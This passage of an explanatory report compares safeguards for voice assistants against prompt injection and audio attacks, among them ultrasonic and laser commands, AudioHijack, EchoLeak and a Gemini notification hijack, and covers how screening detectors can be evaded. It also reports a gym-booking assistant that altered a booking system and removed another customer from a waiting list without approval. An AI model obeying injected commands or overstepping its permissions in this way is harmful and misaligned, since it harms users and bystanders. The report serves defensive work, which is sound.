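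Prompt injections are already common enough on websites for researchers to study them (Khodayari, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*). Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or notes meant to keep AI systems away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google did not say how many pages that involved. The archive also leaves out most social media, as well as private messages and invitations like those that hijacked Gemini.

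There appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal hijacking someone's voice assistant with ultrasound, an altered recording, a phone notification or a tampered speech recogniser. Those attacks are known only from demonstrations, as is EchoLeak, in which a single email could make Microsoft's text assistant Copilot leak data. Microsoft fixed that flaw before any known use, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*.

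The lack of reported cases is only moderate evidence of safety, because a victim who heard nothing wrong would not know to report an attack. But criminals also have little reason to build an ultrasonic transmitter when they can reach victims more cheaply by buying an advert. That could change as assistants gain access to more accounts and payments.

Assistants can also do harm without an attacker. In August 2026, Australia's cyber security agency discussed a news report about an assistant that booked gym classes (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Limiting an assistant's tools and requiring confirmation could prevent accidents like this as well as attacks.

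### How the safeguards compare

The table compares eight safeguards with five attacks from earlier sections. The entries are judgements about what each safeguard would do if it worked as intended, not test results.

| Safeguard | Recorded commands to an Echo | Ultrasonic commands to a phone | Altered recording that leaks a calendar | Hidden question that opens a window | Recogniser that adds a bank transfer |
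|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering ultrasound at the microphone | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Recognising the owner's voice | Yes, unless the attacker copies it | Yes, unless the attacker copies it | No | No | No |
| Screening speech | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | No |
| Restricting tools while handling outside material | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switching off the tool concerned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
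| Precise spoken confirmation | No | No | Yes, if the user listens | Yes, if the user listens | Not reliably |
| Approval on an unlocked screen | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user reads it | Yes, if the user reads it | Yes, if the user reads it |
| Readable record | Only afterwards | Only afterwards | Only afterwards | Only afterwards | Only afterwards |

The table leaves out false answers because most of these safeguards control what an assistant does, not what it tells the user.

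### Filtering at the microphone

Many devices already filter out ultrasound, but only after the microphone has turned an ultrasonic command back into speech, which the filter does not remove. A manufacturer could instead use a microphone that responds less to ultrasound, or check the unfiltered signal for signs of an attack. Users would probably notice no difference, but a software update cannot change the microphone in an old phone.

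An ultrasound filter would not stop commands at an ordinary pitch or commands sent by laser. Kingsley describes *Light Commands*, a 2020 study in which researchers aimed a flickering laser at a device's microphone. The light moved the same tiny part that sound moves, so the device treated it as a voice. The attack worked from about 360 feet away, through a window, but needed a clear line of sight and careful aim.

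### Recognising the owner's voice

An assistant can store a numerical profile of its owner's voice and accept only requests that match it closely enough. The manufacturer has to decide how close the match must be. With a strict setting, the assistant may reject an owner who has a cold, and with a loose one it may accept a relative.

Checking that a command is in the owner's voice would have stopped the Burger King advert and the synthetic voice in *Alexa versus Alexa*. This check is weaker against an attacker who has a recording of the owner, since the NUIT attack got past Siri's check with a copy of the owner's voice.

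Recognising the owner does not help when the owner asks about an altered recording or says "yes" to a misleading question, because the owner really is the one speaking. With the tampered speech recogniser, this safeguard could even give false reassurance, because the owner's real voice triggers the attack.

The check mainly inconveniences other people in the home, who may be unable to use the device. But without it, an assistant may share private information with the wrong person. In Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday*, a parent complains that Alexa+ could not tell a curious child from an adult planning a surprise. The article recommends turning off voice purchases or requiring a four-digit spoken code. A code would stop an attacker who can only play a recorded "yes", but anyone in the room could overhear it, and a voice app posing as Alexa could ask for it.

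### Screening speech for malicious content

A screening program checks a spoken request and blocks it if it seems malicious. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one built on OpenAI's Whisper. Whisper turns the sound into numerical features, and a small classifier averages them over the whole clip and estimates the probability that the speech is malicious. Because the classifier does not wait for a transcript, it takes only 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor.

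The researchers, who work at the company Emvo, tested it on 947 recordings. It caught 293 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged one of 647 safe ones. (A second set of figures in the paper implies that it missed six malicious clips at the same setting instead of seven.)

These results are good but come from easy conditions. Voice actors recorded the clips in studios, in English, and many of the malicious ones were blatant, such as a demand for the user's credit card number. Four of the seven clips the program missed had a lot of background noise, which is normal in a kitchen or car. The one false alarm involved a non-native accent and two people talking at once. One clip is not enough to show that the program treats accents unfairly, but a company would need to test for this before relying on the program.

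As with self-checking against AudioHijack, false alarms would outnumber real attacks if attacks were rare. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, wrongly flagging 0.15% of safe requests would produce about 15 false alarms for each attack.

VoiceSHIELD would probably not have stopped most of the attacks in the table, because a command like "Turn off the lights" is not malicious in itself, even when an attacker plays it. Averaging is also a poor fit for long recordings. It plays down brief sounds, which Ranjan and colleagues count as an advantage, but an instruction hidden in a meeting could be brief. They did not test the program against AudioHijack, whose altered echo contains no spoken instruction. The best detector in the AudioHijack study monitored the model's internal activity, and it too missed more attacks once the attacker adapted.

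Blocking known recordings is no more promising. Meng Chen, who led the AudioHijack work, says in Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* that making a new signal takes about half an hour. David C similarly warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always reword an instruction. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection instead of explaining how it reduces the risk.

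### Treating outside material as untrusted

A developer can mark a stranger's words before the model reads them, for example by putting them between special symbols. Engineers call this "spotlighting". David C says Microsoft has found that it makes injection harder. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a session for app developers, recommends the same technique. But Crosley, in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, quotes Apple's warning that an attacker can write an injection that cancels the marking. A written warning to the model also did little against AudioHijack.

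A stronger approach is to restrict what the assistant can do once it has read something from a stranger. David C endorses a rule from an online exchange involving Willison that the assistant should have no more power than the person whose material it is processing. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's message should not be able to open the user's windows, because the stranger cannot.

This rule would have stopped the attack on Gemini's notifications if the restriction had lasted as long as the message remained in the conversation. The window opened only after the user's next reply, so a restriction that lasted only until Gemini had read the message would have ended too soon.

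The user would lose some convenience. Someone who says, "Read my messages, and turn on the heating if Anna is on her way home," wants a message to determine whether the heating comes on. The assistant would have to ask first or refuse. The rule also depends on knowing which words did not come from the user. It fails when a loudspeaker plays a command that the assistant takes for the user's, or when a tampered recogniser adds a command to the user's speech.

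Google combines several of these methods, but the only figure Gavish gives is a 75% increase in the production of artificial training data, which doesn't measure how many attacks still succeed.

### Limiting tools

Limits on an assistant's tools are easier to trust than the model's ability to recognise attacks, because they still work when an attacker has fooled the model. For example, an assistant with no email tool cannot send an email, even if an attacker tells it to.

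A central recommendation of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is to give an AI system only the access its task requires. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly issued this guidance for organisations, and CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May. One of its examples of excessive access is a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings instead of just those of the person asking.

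The agencies also tell organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data. Assistants now sold to the public are much less restricted. The new Siri and Gemini Live both search users' email, which for most people contains plenty of sensitive data. The guidance is based on the agencies' judgement and does not report tests of how much each measure helps.

Safe tools are not always easy to identify. Crosley describes an example from Apple's session in which an assistant can set and label timers. An injected instruction could put the attacker's words in a label. When the user later asked what timers were running, the assistant would read those words and might follow them in a new conversation.

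OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, a setting that turns off live web access, connections to outside services, file downloads and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user. ChatGPT can still browse stored copies of web pages, so it does not have to contact a site that an attacker controls. The setting also turns off images in replies, which is a sensible precaution because EchoLeak sent out data through an image that Copilot loaded automatically.

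OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It says most users do not need the setting, which is aimed at people at higher risk, such as executives. The announcement gives no test results and does not mention voice mode. But blocking a connection protects data more reliably than training a model to resist attacks, provided OpenAI has not overlooked another way for data to get out. Lockdown Mode would not stop ChatGPT from giving a false answer based on a malicious document.

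### Confirming actions

A confirmation is useful only if the user knows what they are agreeing to. Apple's session distinguishes attacks that choose a new action from those that alter the details of an action the user wanted. For example, if the user says, "Send the notes to Anna," an injected instruction could replace Anna's address with the attacker's. If the assistant then asks only "Shall I send it?", the user would say yes and the notes would go to the attacker.

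The confirmation question should state the action, the recipient and the data. The software that runs the tool should write the question from the details of the model's tool call, because a hijacked model can describe a harmless action while preparing a harmful one. The software should also look up the recipient's address in the user's contacts rather than rely on a name in a message, since the attack on Gemini could put a real contact's name on a scammer's request.

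The security check on the answer must use the same words that the user heard. The simplest way to ensure this is to send the same sentence to the text-to-speech component, the screen and the security check, and to cancel the action if the text-to-speech component skips any of it. Based on its attack, SafeBreach similarly advises developers to track every channel between the assistant and the user, including output that the user does not notice.

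In SafeBreach's window example, Gemini asked aloud only whether the user was still there, then took "yes" as permission to open the window. A safer assistant would not act on a plain "yes". It would say, "A message from a number you don't know asks me to open the bedroom window. I have not opened it. If you want it open, say 'open the bedroom window'."

A user who had heard only "are you there?" would have no reason to mention a window, so the hidden question would not help the attacker. An attacker could still try to persuade the user to say the whole phrase, perhaps by calling it a test, but the user would then at least know which action the phrase described.

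Spoken confirmation is not enough for serious actions such as making a payment or sending an email containing private data. A nearby loudspeaker can play a full phrase as easily as "yes", and a tampered speech recogniser can change what the user said. The assistant could instead require approval on the user's phone, saying, "This will email the titles and times of six meetings to an address that is not in your contacts. Unlock your phone to approve it." The phone would show the full address, because a user might not notice one wrong letter when it is read aloud.

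Apple has built parts of this into its system for app developers. Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* describes how Siri can ask for confirmation or require the user to unlock the device, depending on how risky the action seems at the time. According to Crosley, Siri is more likely to ask before actions that delete something, send data out or change shared content. App developers can make the unlocking rules stricter but not weaker. For apps that use Apple's language models directly, Apple provides a checkpoint that runs before every tool call and can block it. These features can enforce a rule even when the model has followed an injected instruction. Crosley's account of the session includes no measurements of how many attacks the design stops.

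The model should not decide when to ask for approval either, since Voxtral-Mini asked only some of the time in the AudioHijack tests. The six agencies say designers or operators should decide when an action requires approval. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says a person should approve actions such as sending email outside the organisation.

If an assistant asked for confirmation before every task, users would probably start answering before the question ended. Someone who gives it 30 tasks a day would hear about 900 questions a month, and might never hear one caused by an attack. Gadget Hacks mentions a study in which people wanted AI agents to pause before actions with serious consequences. This is good support for asking sometimes, but people who want a pause may still stop listening to the questions.

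An assistant can ask fewer questions by asking only when an action would be harmful or hard to reverse. The agencies recommend sorting actions by likely impact and by whether someone can undo them. The assistant can turn on a lamp without asking. For an ordinary email to a known contact, a short delay with a chance to cancel may work better than a question.

Assistants can also ask fewer questions if users approve some actions in advance. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon's Auto-Buy can buy a product automatically when it reaches a target price. Amazon's Scheduled Actions can instead put items in a cart for the customer to review. Advance approval is reasonable if it covers one product at one price, but setting it up should require a stronger check than a single purchase. Setting up a recurring task, like the one SafeBreach planted in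 Gemini, should too.

Approval on a screen also slows down people who use voice because they cannot look at a screen. A driver would have to park first. A blind user could unlock the phone and use a screen reader, but this takes longer, and the screen reader must read every word of the request.

### Keeping a readable record

A log of the assistant's actions can reveal an attack that nobody heard. The software that runs the tools should write this log, since a hijacked model could leave its own actions out of a summary. An ordinary user could understand a plain-language entry such as "8:00 p.m.: read 14 messages, scheduled task".

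The six agencies recommend logging tool use in a form people can read. They also say agents should not be able to change their own logs, and that a person should review any request to delete them. David C suggests also looking for failed tool calls, because an attacker may need several attempts to succeed. One failed call means little, but a series might warn a company before any data leaks.

A record of the assistant's activity would have shown the Bluetooth connection in *Alexa versus Alexa*, the email that leaked a calendar, and the false name in Gemini's memory. To reveal the tampered speech recogniser, the record would need to include both the transcript and the original audio.

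Keeping that much information creates a privacy risk, especially if it includes recordings of people at home. A company could delete the audio after a few days and keep the list of actions for longer. A record also helps only if someone reads it. OpenAI gives administrators of business accounts detailed logs, but a family has no security team to check such logs. At home, an immediate notification when the assistant schedules a new task or emails an unfamiliar address would be more useful than a long history.

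### What users can do now

The most useful step is to disconnect anything the assistant does not need. Someone who uses it only for music and timers loses nothing by removing its access to email, messages and the calendar. Fox News suggests that iPhone users install updates and then review the features under "Apple Intelligence & Siri" in Settings. Updates can fix known flaws, but they do not reduce how much personal data an assistant can reach.

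The settings that The Hacker News lists would protect people from the notification attack, but would also turn off spoken messages. A driver who wants to keep spoken messages could instead disconnect Gemini from windows, heating and other devices at home, and check any unusual request against the original message.

Disconnecting email protects more data, but the user loses spoken searches, summaries and drafts. Someone who uses these features every day might reasonably keep email connected and ask the assistant to summarise only messages from people they know. Lockdown Mode is a broader option for ChatGPT users who work with confidential material. They can turn it on under Security in Settings and turn it off when they need live information from the web, but turning it off restores the risk.

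On an Echo, owners can turn off voice purchases or require a code for them in the Alexa app. Turning them off is safer, and only a minor inconvenience for people who normally shop on a screen. If an assistant can remember facts or schedule tasks, it is worth occasionally checking its saved facts and scheduled tasks for anything unfamiliar.

People can avoid the confirmed telephone scam by not letting an assistant find a company's number. The Michigan Attorney General recommends using the number on a bill, in a confirmation email or on the company's own website. Paying by credit card also makes it easier to dispute a charge, whereas money sent by gift card or bank transfer is very hard to recover.

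Amazon has added a tool to its shopping assistant that lets US customers check whether a message came from the company. This could help with a suspicious email or text, but if the suspicious request came from the assistant itself, opening Amazon's app or website to check would be safer.
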